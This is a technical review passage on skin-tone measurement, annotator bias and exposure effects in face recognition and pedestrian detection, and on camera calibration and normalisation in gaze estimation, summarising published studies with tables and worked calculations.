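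Real distortions can be larger. Howard and colleagues had many photographs of their 345 subjects, taken over several years with different cameras in one building with standard office lighting. On average, a person's lightest and darkest photographs differed by 38 or 39 units of L*, while the averages for Black and white subjects differed by only 13. Lightness in the photographs correlated with lightness on the colorimeter at 0.45. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the researchers used images from a single day and subtracted each camera's average brightness, and it reached 0.92 with a single camera and a neutral grey background. The grey background helps because its true colour is known, so any change in its appearance must come from the light or the camera.

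Without such a reference, a program cannot easily tell dark skin in bright light from paler skin in dim light, since both can produce the same pixels. Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *True to Tone?*, extracted skin colours from 827 studio portraits and used them to render virtual people. The colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin, despite the controlled lighting in the portraits. Weir and colleagues computed ITA from close-ups taken through a dermoscope, a magnifier with its own light for examining moles. Even with that lighting, agreement with the colorimeter was between 0.00 and 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

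### How far annotators disagree

People correct for lighting better than simple programs do. Cook and colleagues showed 1,523 raters photographs of eight people, with three cameras used for each person. One camera recorded faces about 22 L* units darker than another, which is nearly three steps on the Monk scale. The raters' answers differed between cameras by the equivalent of only 5 or 6 units.

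But the subjects' race also influenced the raters. They rated white subjects about two Monk steps lighter than Black subjects with the same measured lightness. The study had only eight subjects, and only two pairs closely matched in lightness, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The direction is clearer, because Asian, Black, Hispanic and white raters all showed it. Recruiting more raters, or more diverse ones, would not average out this shared bias.

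The raters' own race had a much smaller effect. Black raters chose tones about a third of a step lighter than white raters did for the same pictures. Race mattered more when people rated themselves. In a separate study of 1,747 people, those who identified as white placed themselves more than one Monk step lighter than Asian, Black and Hispanic people with the same measured lightness did. Showing the scale on a white background instead of a grey one shifted the answers by 0.7 of a step.

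Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, tested whether annotators' location affects how they rate skin tone. They made the MST-E dataset, which has 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 people who together cover all ten Monk tones. Each person posed in several kinds of light within four hours, so their skin had no time to tan or fade. Monk chose the most representative picture of each person and approved its tone label. Teams may use MST-E to train annotators or test models, but not to train models.

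Five annotators in each of five countries (Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines) then labelled every image. Annotators within a country agreed closely, but ratings differed between countries. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India placed one woman's skin at tones 3 to 5, while those in the United States placed it at 5 to 7. The annotators' median rating across all five countries was within one tone of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two annotators from each of five regions for difficult images, and suggest that one from each is enough for well-lit images.

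This recommendation is sensible for regional differences, but it doesn't address Cook and colleagues' objection. Monk's labels are also visual judgements, so a bias that all viewers share would not show up as a disagreement with him.

An annotator's own skin tone may matter less. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) found no significant effect among 165 annotators in the United States, but 78% of them were white, so the test could easily have missed one. Annotators agreed more when they could see a face than when they saw only a patch of skin. The direction of the scale, light to dark or dark to light, affected how certain they were. Barrett and colleagues also reviewed 50 computer vision papers, and only nine of them described the labelling process, analysed its uncertainty and gave the resulting distribution of tones.

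### Classifiers for skin tone

Labelling skin tone by hand is slow, so several groups have trained networks to do it. In *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) assembled 7,299 images in six skin-tone classes, from pale to dark. Six annotators labelled the images, and Lu kept an image only if at least four agreed. With finer scales such as Monk's, annotators reached a consensus on fewer than 30% of the images.

A network trained on TrueSkin chose the right class for 74.18% of its test images. A conventional program that computed ITA from the skin pixels was right for 24.84%, close to the 17% expected from guessing. Five open multimodal models scored between 40% and 49% and tended to choose classes that were too light. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

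The 74% accuracy probably overstates how well the network would do on ordinary photographs. Discarding images that people disagreed about removed the hardest cases. About three quarters of the images came from an image generator, including 1,563 of the 1,701 in the darkest class, so the network may partly have learned how that generator draws dark skin. On Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of medical photographs, the network's accuracy fell to 30.61%, partly because Fitzpatrick types do not correspond exactly to Lu's six classes.

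The Skin Tone in the Wild dataset contains real photographs labeled on the full Monk scale. Matias and colleagues built it by combining 42,313 images of 3,564 people from existing open collections. One expert gave each person a single tone for all their pictures, and two others checked the tones for 1,000 people. SkinToneNet, a model trained on this dataset, predicts skin tone from the whole image.

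| Test images | Exact tone | Within one tone |
|---|---|---|
| Skin Tone in the Wild, new people | 43% | 87% |
| MST-E, all images | 40% | 86% |
| MST-E, Monk's chosen images | 64% | 100% |
| FACET | 27% | 70% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 26% | 71% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 28% |

These figures depend on a subject-disjoint split. When Matias and colleagues let the same people appear in training and testing, accuracy averaged over the ten tones was 90.5%. The same network scored 35.6% on people who were not in its training data.

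SkinToneNet did better with the whole image than with the skin alone, perhaps because the surroundings reveal the lighting. Another possible explanation is that the network used the look of the source collection as a clue to skin tone, since most of the people with tones 7 to 10 came from two collections, especially CASIA-Face-Africa. The result on MST-E, which was not used in training, suggests that this is not the main reason the network works, but the lower scores on the last two datasets mean it may still have some effect.

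"Within one tone", or off-by-one accuracy, is a reasonable measure when neighbouring tones are hard to tell apart, but it can hide serious errors. A classifier that labels everybody one tone too light, except people already at tone 1, would have an off-by-one accuracy of 100%. Yet it would report that a dataset has nobody with tone 10 and would move everyone with tone 6 into the lighter half of the scale. Guessing can also score well on a skewed dataset. If 80% of the faces have tones 2 to 4, a program that always answers 3 scores at least 80%. High scores are also easier to get with fewer classes, since random guessing scores 28% with ten classes, 44% with six and 100% with two. A table of true tones against predicted tones would show all of these problems.

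### Skin tone, ancestry and race

Skin tone is a colour, ancestry is where a person's ancestors came from, and race is a social category whose definition varies between countries and over time. They are correlated, but none determines the others. Of the ten patients with Fitzpatrick type IV skin in Weir and colleagues' study, four were white, two were Black, one was Asian, one was American Indian and two gave another race. A person with roots in southern India and a person with roots in West Africa can have the same skin tone and very different faces.

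Race, ancestry and skin tone all have drawbacks as labels. Racial categories from one country may make no sense in another, and a stranger who assigns them from a photograph may be wrong. Ancestry is often mixed or partly unknown. Asking the subjects, as the makers of the FHIBE dataset did, avoids guesses by strangers but doesn't make the categories uniform. Skin tone is easier to define, but it omits face shape, hair and other features that may affect a model, and labels assigned by eye reintroduce racial categories. In four of the papers that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, the skin-tone categories were racial terms, such as "Asian-skin".

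The most useful label depends on the kind of error. Howard and colleagues cite one study in which Black subjects had more false matches than white subjects, and skin tone did not explain the difference. In another, Black subjects had more false non-matches, and the better explanation was that some cameras took poor pictures of darker skin. The first result is less certain than it appears because it relies on skin tone estimated from photographs.

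Howard and colleagues showed how such estimates can mislead. They simulated face recognition scores that depended on age, gender and measured skin lightness, but not on race. They then ran a standard statistical procedure 1,000 times to select the factors that best predicted the scores. When the lightness values came from colorimeter readings, the procedure selected lightness in 97% of runs and race in 17%. When they came from uncontrolled photographs, it selected lightness in only 29% of runs and race in nearly all of them. Race was correlated with true lightness and had been recorded accurately, so it predicted the scores better than a noisy measurement of lightness did. A study based on ordinary photographs can therefore wrongly suggest that race affects scores and skin tone doesn't.

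## Lighting, exposure and darker skin

Light does more than distort measurements of skin tone. It also determines how much detail of a face reaches the model.

That depends partly on the skin's reflectance, the fraction of incoming light that it sends back. Vemury and Sirotin (2022), in *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, report colorimeter readings from the faces of more than 1,000 volunteers at a centre that tests biometric systems for the US Department of Homeland Security. Lightness, L*, ranged from 23 to 66. Because L* follows human perception, which compresses large differences in light, the physical range is wider than these numbers suggest. The standard conversion to reflectance is

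$$R = \left(\frac{L^* + 16}{116}\right)^3$$

This gives a reflectance of 3.8% for the darkest face and 35% for the lightest, a ratio of about nine.

### From the lamp to the stored pixel

Some of the light that hits skin reflects off the surface as shine. The rest enters the skin, where melanin absorbs some of it and the remainder scatters back out. Shine is about equally strong on everybody, but darker skin absorbs more of the light that enters, so shine stands out more against it.

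Suppose a lighter face sends 10,000 photons to one sensor pixel, and a darker face with a fifth of the reflectance sends 2,000. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies between exposures even if nothing moves. An average count of N has a standard deviation of √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N = √N, which is 100 for the lighter face and about 45 for the darker one. A faint line that reflects 5% less light than the skin around it lowers the count on the lighter face by 500 photons, five times the noise. On the darker face it lowers the count by 100, only 2.2 times the noise.

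In good light this difference seldom matters for recognising a face, because a network combines many pixels, though it can matter for fainter signals such as the pulse. In dim light the gap widens because the electronics also add noise. If the room has a hundredth of the light and the electronics add noise equivalent to five photons, the two ratios fall to 8.9 and 3.0. A longer shutter time brings in more photons but increases motion blur, while a wider aperture does so with a shallower zone of sharp focus. Raising the gain brings in no more photons and multiplies the signal and the noise alike, so the picture gets brighter but hardly any clearer.

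Automatic exposure chooses these settings, and simple versions aim for a fixed average brightness over the whole frame. The light and dark skin colours from the previous section, with L* of 65 and 35, reflect about 34% and 8.5% of the light. If each face fills a fifth of the frame in front of a white wall that reflects 80%, and the camera scales the average to 18% of the sensor's maximum, the lighter face ends up at 8.6% of the maximum and the darker one at 2.3%. In front of a dark curtain that reflects 5%, the same rule puts the darker face at 27% and the lighter one at 57%, where a shiny forehead may exceed the maximum. Many cameras avoid this by setting the exposure for the face, but that only works if the software can find it.

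White balance multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors so that white objects look white. A yellow lamp gives off little blue light, so the camera multiplies the blue values, and the noise in them, by a large factor. Melanin absorbs blue light more strongly than red, which makes the blue values of a dark face especially noisy under such a lamp.

Next, a tone curve converts the light levels into stored numbers, usually from 0 to 255. A typical curve gives dark tones more of them than a straight line would, so the darker face at 2.3% of the maximum gets a value of about 46 instead of 6. But many cameras also increase the contrast of the middle tones and flatten both ends of the scale, which removes contrast from very dark and very bright faces.

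Clipping occurs when light falls outside the range the camera can store. Every spot above the maximum becomes 255, and every spot too dark to register becomes 0 or random noise, so the differences between those spots are lost.

Cameras also need a reference for correct colour. Film-era photo labs adjusted their colour printing using Shirley cards, which showed a light-skinned woman and were named after an early Kodak model. A print could match the card well while darker skin lost detail. Digital charts have a milder version of this problem. Vemury and Sirotin found that the skin-like patches on two common calibration charts start at an L* of 36, which leaves out nearly the darkest third of the range they had measured on real faces. The trade news site Biometric Update reports in *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* that L* varied from 30 to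 71 between sensors in Vemury and Sirotin's pictures of one person, taken on the same day in the same lighting.

### Homeland Security's tests of cameras

In 2018 the Department of Homeland Security tested eleven commercial systems that photograph faces automatically. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) analysed the results in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*. A diverse group of 363 people used the systems in a controlled environment. The same leading commercial algorithm compared all the pictures, so any difference between the systems had to come from how they took them.

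The researchers estimated each person's skin reflectance from a separate enrolment photograph. They then used linear models to relate reflectance, gender, age, height and eyewear to transaction time and to the similarity score between two pictures of the same person. Reflectance had the strongest overall effect. People with darker skin had longer transactions and lower scores, and reflectance predicted both better than self-identified race did.

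Unlike the other effects, the reflectance effect varied in size between systems. It was smaller in the more accurate systems and almost negligible in the most accurate one, so dark skin did not have to lower scores, at least in a controlled room with a good camera. A lower score is an error only if it falls below the threshold.

The systems in that test are now old, but the department has since repeated it. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) modelled the scores of 148 combinations of camera and algorithm from the 2019 and 2020 tests, keeping only the factors that improved each model. Face lightness stayed in 61% of the models and race in 6%, and every model that included race also included lightness. With the 2021 test included, Vemury and Sirotin found skin-tone effects in 85 of 158 combinations. The scores depended on skin tone among volunteers who identified as Black but not among those who identified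 as white, as one would expect if brightness matters mainly when a face is too dark for the camera.

The systems also differed greatly in how many people they identified. The best identified more than 98% of people in every group. The median system missed the test's target for people with darker skin, and the worst had a 10% difference between skin tones.

### Brightness in pairs of mugshots

Face recognition compares two pictures, so the exposure of both matters. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) studied this with 127,319 images from MORPH, a collection of mugshots with frontal poses, a grey background and consistent indoor lighting. For each image, they averaged the brightness of the forehead and upper cheeks, leaving out hair, eyes, lips and beards. They called the darkest 5% of images strongly under-exposed, the brightest 5% strongly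 over-exposed, and the middle 70% middle-exposed.

The table gives false match rates for ArcFace, a widely used open method, with one threshold for everybody. In the last column, both images in each pair were strongly over-exposed for white people and strongly under-exposed for African Americans, because the opposite exposure errors were rare.

| Group | Mean brightness (0–255) | False match rate, both middle-exposed | False match rate, both badly exposed |
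|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 188 | 0.010% | 0.026% |
| White women | 191 | 0.036% | 0.101% |
| African American men | 139 | 0.037% | 0.046% |
| African American women | 144 | 0.327% | 0.519% |

Bad exposure raised false matches in all four groups, and a commercial algorithm had the same pattern. Wu and colleagues attribute this to lost information, because two strangers look more alike when brightness varies less within each face. On average, skin pixels differed from the face's mean brightness by about 35 in middle-exposed images and by 23 to 27 at the two extremes.

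When one image was too dark and the other too bright, false matches became rarer, but the scores of genuine pairs fell even further, so the algorithm was worse at telling pairs of the same person from pairs of different people.

Exposure explains only a small part of the differences between the groups. Even with good exposure, ArcFace had 34 times as many false matches for African American women as for white men. The commercial algorithm had 2.7 times as many for African American women as for white men, but fewer for African American men than for white men. The effect of exposure is also uncertain, because the study did not photograph the same people at several exposures, and the images with the darkest faces probably include more people with the darkest skin.

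Wu and colleagues found the best separation at a face brightness between about 160 and 205. Around 60% of white people's images were in this range, but only 24% of African American men's and 28% of African American women's. They recommend adjusting the light for each person to reach this range. This would improve the algorithm's results, but it would make some dark-skinned people look paler than they are, and the international standard for passport photographs requires natural skin tones.

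Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, studied genuine pairs from the same collection. They used only images of women, to avoid the effects of beards, with 33,470 pairs for white women and 82,572 for African American women. They used d-prime unusually, to measure the distance between the two groups' genuine scores, so a smaller value is better and zero would mean equal scores.

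Initially, African American women had better scores, with a mean of about 0.76 against 0.72 for white women and a d-prime of about 0.52 between the groups. Pangelinan and colleagues then selected pairs in three ways.

- They computed the difference in median brightness between the two images in each pair, and matched every white woman's pair to an African American woman's pair with the same difference. Among the 1,000 matches with the smallest differences, d-prime was 46.8% lower. Among the best 10,000 it was 24.2% lower.
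- They counted the peaks in each image's brightness distribution. A single peak tended to indicate poor lighting. They kept pairs in which one image had at least three peaks and the other at least two, and drew 3,000 pairs per group. D-prime was 57.6% lower.
- They matched the full brightness distributions of all four images, two of each woman. In the best 1,000 matches, d-prime was 30.6% lower, but both groups' mean scores rose the most, by 5.9% for white women and 3.7% for African American women.

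Much of the original gap came from over-exposed light skin. In white women's single-peak images, the peak was usually between 240 and 255, which is nearly white. In 40% of these images, at least a quarter of the skin pixels were above 240, bright enough to obscure facial features. In the selected pairs, white women's scores rose more than African American women's, so the gap narrowed.

These reductions come from choosing easier test pairs for a fixed model, so they do not show what retraining on better-lit images would do. Pairs with nearly identical brightness may also be easier for other reasons. For example, they may be more likely to come from the same session or to have been taken a short time apart. The study covers only genuine scores, while the larger problem for African American women in mugshots is false matches.

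### Pedestrians in low light

The evidence on how much skin tone matters in pedestrian detection is mixed, and one prominent result changed after revision. Skin tone might matter less than in face recognition, because the system detects a whole person and clothes cover most of the skin.

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs of 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. The first version reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 7.14 percentage points in the daytime and 9.86 at night. This gap disappeared in the revised version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*. There, the detectors missed about 27% of both groups in the daytime. At night they missed 47.2% of lighter-skinned people and 44.0% of darker-skinned people, a difference that was not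 statistically significant.

These averages warrant caution because the percentages imply that the night images included only 119 darker-skinned people. The four specialised pedestrian detectors also missed between 73% and 93% of both groups at night, which leaves little room for a difference between the groups. The four general detectors missed far fewer people, and all four missed lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. At night, the detectors failed most clearly with children, missing 63% of them compared with 38% of adults.

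Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, darkened photographs from FACET, which has Monk skin-tone labels, by multiplying every pixel value by a factor between 0 and 1. The detector got worse for everybody as the images got darker, and at every level it did best on the lightest skin and worst on the darkest. But in unaltered photographs that annotators had labelled as dimly lit, it did about equally well on light and dark skin, while in well-lit photographs it did better on lighter skin.

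The trend reversed when Pathiraja and colleagues removed images that showed people with different skin tones together, and the detector found darker-skinned people more reliably. In a driving simulator, where they placed similarly dressed figures in the same streets, skin tone made little difference, though they had only one figure for each skin tone. Together, these studies show that a darkened photograph is a poor substitute for one taken in the dark, but they do not establish that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often in low light.

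### What brightness and colour augmentation can imitate

Data augmentation randomly alters training images while keeping their labels the same. Developers often vary brightness, contrast and colour because doing so takes very little work or computation and stops a model from relying on one exposure. Multiplying the colour channels by different factors imitates errors in white balance, and bending the tone curve imitates a different camera's processing. Such changes are unsuitable for models that judge colour, such as skin-tone classifiers, because they can make the labels wrong.

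Darkening an image in software leaves it with less noise than a real dim exposure. To turn the lighter face's 10,000 photons into 2,000, a program can undo the tone curve and divide the light level by five. This also reduces the noise from 100 to 20, whereas a real exposure with 2,000 photons has noise of about 45. The program therefore has to add random noise with a standard deviation of 40, since 20² + 40² = 2,000, the square of the correct noise. Otherwise, the model trains on dark images with too little noise. This could be one reason that artificial and real dimness gave different results in the pedestrian study, though real dim scenes also contain lamps, shadows and motion blur.

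Brightening a dark image is less useful than capturing more light, because it amplifies the noise along with the signal. Multiplying a 2,000-photon signal by five raises the noise to about 224 and leaves the signal-to-noise ratio at about 45. A real exposure with 10,000 photons has noise of 100 and a ratio of 100.

No adjustment can restore clipped detail. If two spots on a forehead should have had values of 270 and 300, the camera stores both as 255. Halving the brightness afterward makes both about 128, whereas an exposure at half the light would have kept them different. A network can learn to fill these areas with plausible detail, but that detail is based on other people's faces, which is dangerous in a system meant to tell people apart.

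Augmentation also adds no new people to the training data. Darkening a photograph of a light-skinned person doesn't reproduce how strongly shine stands out on dark skin, and it leaves face shape and hair unchanged. Li and colleagues suggest varying brightness and contrast in training to reduce the gaps in detection between groups of pedestrians, but did not train a detector to test this.

### Better pictures or a better model

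Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct comparison in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*. They tested two face-recognition kiosks with 624 volunteers before a wide release. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture of two people, and the other failed with 44. The worse kiosk used an old face detector from OpenCV, a popular free software library.

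To test whether the detector was at fault, the researchers ran three detectors on the better kiosk's pictures and on enrolment photographs of the same volunteers. The table shows the share of images in which each detector missed the face.

| Detector | Kiosk pictures | Enrolment photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's older detector | 8.36% | 0.32% |
| Dlib's older detector | 4.02% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

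On the kiosk pictures, OpenCV's older detector failed far more often on darker skin. For people without glasses or head coverings, a statistical model estimated a failure rate of 0.28% for the lightest skin and 24.34% for the darkest. Adding race did not improve the model's predictions once it included skin lightness.

The older detectors almost never failed on the enrolment photographs, and the neural network almost never failed on the kiosk pictures. But the enrolment photographs weren't just better lit. A member of staff supervised them, and the volunteers took off their glasses and hats and looked straight at the camera. The neural network differed from the older detectors in design as well as training data, so its success doesn't prove that more varied training images were responsible. Finding a face is also easier than recognising it and needs less detail.

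The choice of remedy depends partly on who controls the camera. At a passport office or an airport kiosk, the operator can install soft, even lighting, set the exposure for each face and check for clipping before the person leaves. Pangelinan and colleagues recommend this for mugshots and driving licences too, because it raised the scores of both groups in their selected pairs. A phone app's developer can set the exposure for the face and ask the user to move towards a window, but many users will still be in dim rooms, so the training set needs real recordings of people with varied skin tones in dim light, with augmentation to fill in the light levels between those recorded. If the face is clipped, the app should prompt the user to take another picture.

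## Camera calibration and placement in gaze estimation

Gaze estimation uses an image of a person's face to infer where they are looking. Driver-monitoring systems use it to check whether a driver is watching the road, and psychologists use it to measure attention through a webcam. Exposure and white balance affect it as they affect face recognition, but the camera's lens and position matter more than in most vision tasks because the answer is a direction relative to the camera. Moving the camera changes both the image and the correct answer.

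A gaze model usually outputs gaze direction as two angles, and its error is the angle between that direction and the true one. For a person 600 mm from a screen, an error of 5° shifts the estimated gaze point by about 52 mm.

### How the camera changes the face

The pinhole model treats the lens as a single point that all the light passes through. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ then has a width in the image of

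$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, which depends on both the lens and the resolution. A face 150 mm wide at 600 mm spans 250 pixels if the focal length is 1,000 pixels, and 175 pixels if it is 700. With the first camera, the face would also span 175 pixels if the person moved back to 857 mm, so the size of a face cannot reveal its distance unless the focal length is known.

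The camera's position also affects gaze estimation. Suppose somebody looks straight ahead at a camera 60 cm away at eye level. If the camera moves up by 20 cm, it views the face from arctan(20/60) ≈ 18° higher, and the upper eyelids may hide more of the irises. The person is still looking straight ahead, but the correct gaze estimate has changed from 0° to 18° below the camera.

At a distance of about 60 cm, a 13 cm difference in users' eye height, roughly the average difference between men and women, changes the vertical angle between a fixed camera and the user's eyes by about 12°. A badly placed kiosk camera can therefore produce a performance gap between men and women even if the training set had equal numbers of each.

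Geometric calibration finds a camera's focal length, image centre and lens distortion, as well as its position and orientation relative to another object, such as a screen. To calibrate the lens, a developer usually takes photographs from several angles of a checkerboard with squares of known size. Software then searches for the values that best predict where the squares' corners appear in the photographs.

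### Data normalisation

Developers who know the camera's geometry can remove much of its effect before an image reaches the model. Data normalisation, a five-step procedure, redraws each photograph as if one standard camera had taken it from a standard distance. Sugano and colleagues proposed the procedure, and *It's Written All Over Your Face* (2016) applies it to images of the whole face.

1. Estimate the head pose. A program finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and fits a three-dimensional face model to them. This gives the position $p$ of the face centre relative to the camera, its distance $d$, and the direction $h$ of the head's left-right axis.
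2. Rotate a virtual camera towards the face. It has the same position as the real camera but points directly at the face centre. It also rolls to line up with the head, so a tilted head appears upright.
3. Fix the distance by scaling $d$ to a standard value, $d_n$.
4. Warp the image to match what the virtual camera would record.
5. Rotate the gaze label into the virtual camera's coordinates.

The rotation matrix $R$ has the virtual camera's three axes as its rows:

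$$R = \begin{bmatrix} x^\top \\ y^\top \\ z^\top \end{bmatrix}, \qquad z = \frac{p}{d}, \qquad y = \frac{z \times h}{\lVert z \times h \rVert}, \qquad x = y \times z$$

The scaling matrix $S$ and the camera matrix $C$, which holds the focal length and the image centre $(c_x, c_y)$, are

$$S = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & d_n/d \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} f & 0 & c_x \\ 0 & f & c_y \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

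With $C_o$ for the original camera and $C_n$ for the virtual one, the warp and the new gaze label are

$$W = C_n S R\, C_o^{-1}, \qquad g_n = R g$$

The program moves a pixel at $(u, v)$ by multiplying $(u, v, 1)$ by $W$ and dividing the result by its third number. *Recurrent CNN for 3D Gaze Estimation using Appearance and Shape Cues* (2018) prints the two camera matrices in the opposite order, so anyone who copies the formula should check which way it maps the pixels.

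*ETH-XGaze* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2020) sets the standard distance to 300 mm and the virtual focal length to 960 pixels. A 150 mm face then spans 960 × 150 / 300 = 480 pixels, whichever camera took the picture. The warp enlarges a face that spanned 250 pixels in the original image 1.92 times, and one that spanned 175 pixels 2.74 times. The second face will look blurrier because enlarging an image adds no detail.

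Early versions of the method multiplied the gaze label by $S$ as well as $R$. According to the review *Appearance-based Gaze Estimation With Deep Learning* (2021), later researchers dropped the scaling because it cannot change where a person is actually looking. If the real distance is 600 mm and the standard one is 300 mm, scaling would change the label for a gaze 10° from the camera's axis to 19°.

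Normalisation cannot remove every effect of the camera. Head pose varies in six ways, three of position and three of rotation. *MPIIGaze* (2017) explains that if the eye region were flat, the warp would reduce these to two, the vertical and horizontal angles from which the camera views the head. Moving the camera changes these angles. The virtual camera only rotates in place, so it cannot show a part of the iris that an eyelid hid from the real camera. The 18° from the raised camera therefore remains after normalisation, and a model can learn to handle it only from training images taken at such angles.

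Faces also aren't flat, and the warp can't correct the resulting differences in magnification. If the tip of the nose is 30 mm nearer the camera than the eyes, it is magnified about 11% more than the eyes when they are 300 mm from the camera, but only 5% more when they are 600 mm away. *Learning to Personalize in Appearance-Based Gaze Tracking* (2018) assumes that these differences in depth are small compared with the distance to the camera, and acknowledges that some errors of rotation and scale will remain.

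### What a calibration error does

If the software assumes a focal length of 1,000 pixels when the real value is 700, it will place the 175-pixel face at 857 mm instead of 600 mm. The face still has the right size after the warp, because the errors in focal length and distance cancel out.

The errors in the angles do not cancel. If the face centre is 200 pixels to the side of the image centre, its true direction from the camera is arctan(200/700) = 15.9°, but the software calculates 11.3°, so the virtual camera's rotation is wrong by 4.6°. This error enters the gaze labels during training, and it appears again in use when the software rotates the model's prediction back into the real camera's coordinates. The error is zero for a face in the middle of the image and grows towards the edges, so subtracting a constant would not fix it.

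The software finds the gaze point on the screen by extending a line from the face in the estimated direction until it meets the screen. Even if the direction is correct, starting the line 257 mm too far away moves the point by 69 mm when the gaze is 15° from perpendicular to the screen. An error of 2° in the camera's tilt relative to the screen moves it by another 21 mm.

Some newer methods need less information. *MAGE* (2025) standardises the focal length and uses only a box around the face, with no estimate of head pose or distance. *FlexGaze* (Li and Soleymani, 2026) uses a box around the head and the camera's focal length and image centre. It also randomly shifts and resizes the box during training, because face detectors draw it differently. This made the model less sensitive to the box's position than two rival models, but had only a small effect on accuracy. Without the random changes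 in the first stage of training, the average error over eight test sets rose from 11.45° to 11.82°.

### Personal calibration

Even with a perfectly calibrated camera, part of the error comes from the user's eyes. People see fine detail with the fovea, a small pit in the retina that usually lies slightly to one side of the eye's optical axis. The line of sight therefore differs from the direction the eye appears to point, typically by about 5°, and the angle varies from person to person. An ordinary photograph doesn't show the fovea, so a model trained on thousands of people can learn the average angle but not a new user's own, however varied its training data.

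Personal calibration measures and corrects the steady errors a gaze model makes for a particular user. The user looks at several known targets, and the software compares the model's estimates with the true directions. If the estimates are always 3° too far left, the software shifts them 3° to the right. It can also correct a steady error caused by the shape of somebody's eyelids, which may make the model place their gaze too low. Calibration does not correct errors that vary from one frame to the next.

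The webcam eye tracker *EyeTheia* (Pather, Martignène and colleagues, 2026) is calibrated by retraining its whole network on one picture for each of 13 targets. Before calibration, a network trained on phone images and one trained on laptop images had average errors of 23.9% and 24.1% of the screen's diagonal, respectively, when tested on laptop users new to both networks. If the targets were spread evenly over the screen, always guessing the centre would have given an error of about 27%, so neither network was much use at that stage. Calibration substantially reduced both errors.

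Some of that improvement may be unrelated to the person's eyes. The phone network outputs a position in centimetres relative to the camera. EyeTheia converts this to pixels as if the camera were at the centre of the screen, but a laptop's camera is normally above it. Personal calibration can correct a constant error from this mismatch as well as one caused by an unusual eye, so the improvement alone doesn't show which was corrected.

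For the same reason, moving the camera can spoil the calibration. In *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) calibrated nine people in a driving simulator with 25 targets each. The average error on targets left out of the fitting was 0.38°, but each person kept nearly the same posture in front of the same camera. Cao and colleagues have not tested whether the calibration still works after the camera set-up changes. For recordings of real driving, they fitted a new calibration to each sequence, using 30% of its frames.

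### What the main datasets vary

The table compares four datasets that researchers often use to train gaze models. The head angles for MPIIFaceGaze are those of MPIIGaze, the dataset it extends. The last column gives the error that Li and Soleymani measured for a baseline that always predicts the test set's average gaze direction. For Gaze360, this figure covers only images with a detectable face.

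| Dataset | People | Cameras | Light | Largest head angles (horizontal, vertical) | Error of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPIIFaceGaze | 15 | Laptop webcams | Everyday | 15°, 30° | 11.75° |
| GazeCapture | 1,474 | Phones and tablets | Everyday | 30°, 40° | 7.78° |
| Gaze360 | 238 | Panoramic camera | Indoors and outdoors | 90°, unknown | 51.48° |
| ETH-XGaze | 110 | 18 digital SLR cameras | 16 controlled settings | 80°, 80° | 42.64° |

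GazeCapture has nearly a hundred times as many people as MPIIFaceGaze, but they were all looking at a small screen next to the camera. Their gaze directions are within about 20° of the camera, which is why predicting the same direction for every image does so well.

ETH-XGaze has the opposite strengths. Each subject sat about a metre from a large screen with their head on a rest, and looked at one dot after another while 18 cameras photographed them from different angles. But the subjects were all aged 19 to 41, and about 85% of the dots appeared under full lighting. Zhang and colleagues also put polarising filters on the lamps and cameras to reduce shine on the skin. A model trained only on these images therefore gets few examples of the shine that stands out on dark skin in many ordinary photographs.

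### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Normalisation makes images from different datasets compatible (*Appearance-Based Gaze Estimation in the Wild*, 2015), so researchers can train a model on one dataset and test it on another. In *UniGaze* (2025), Qin, Zhang and Sugano did this with ResNet-50, a widely used network, and their own model, UniGaze-H. Each cell of the table gives the average error for ResNet-50, then for UniGaze-H. The last row is for models trained on the training parts of these four datasets and a fifth, EYEDIAP, and tested on the parts held back.

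| Trained on | MPIIFaceGaze | GazeCapture | Gaze360 | ETH-XGaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-XGaze | 6.75° → 5.57° | 10.08° → 6.56° | 19.80° → 11.19° | – |
| MPIIFaceGaze | – | 6.75° → 4.87° | 27.92° → 21.28° | 32.80° → 33.11° |
| GazeCapture | 5.84° → 4.89° | – | 25.33° → 17.77° | 26.56° → 22.67° |
| Gaze360 | 10.25° → 5.43° | 9.90° → 6.48° | – | 18.83° → 16.39° |
| All five | 5.88° → 5.08° | 3.59° → 3.20° | 10.55° → 9.07° | 5.04° → 4.46° |

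Errors on different datasets are hard to compare directly. The ResNet-50 trained on ETH-XGaze had an error of 10.08° on GazeCapture, which is worse than the 7.78° from giving the same answer for every image. Its error on Gaze360 was almost twice as large, at 19.80°, but far lower than the error from a constant answer on that dataset.

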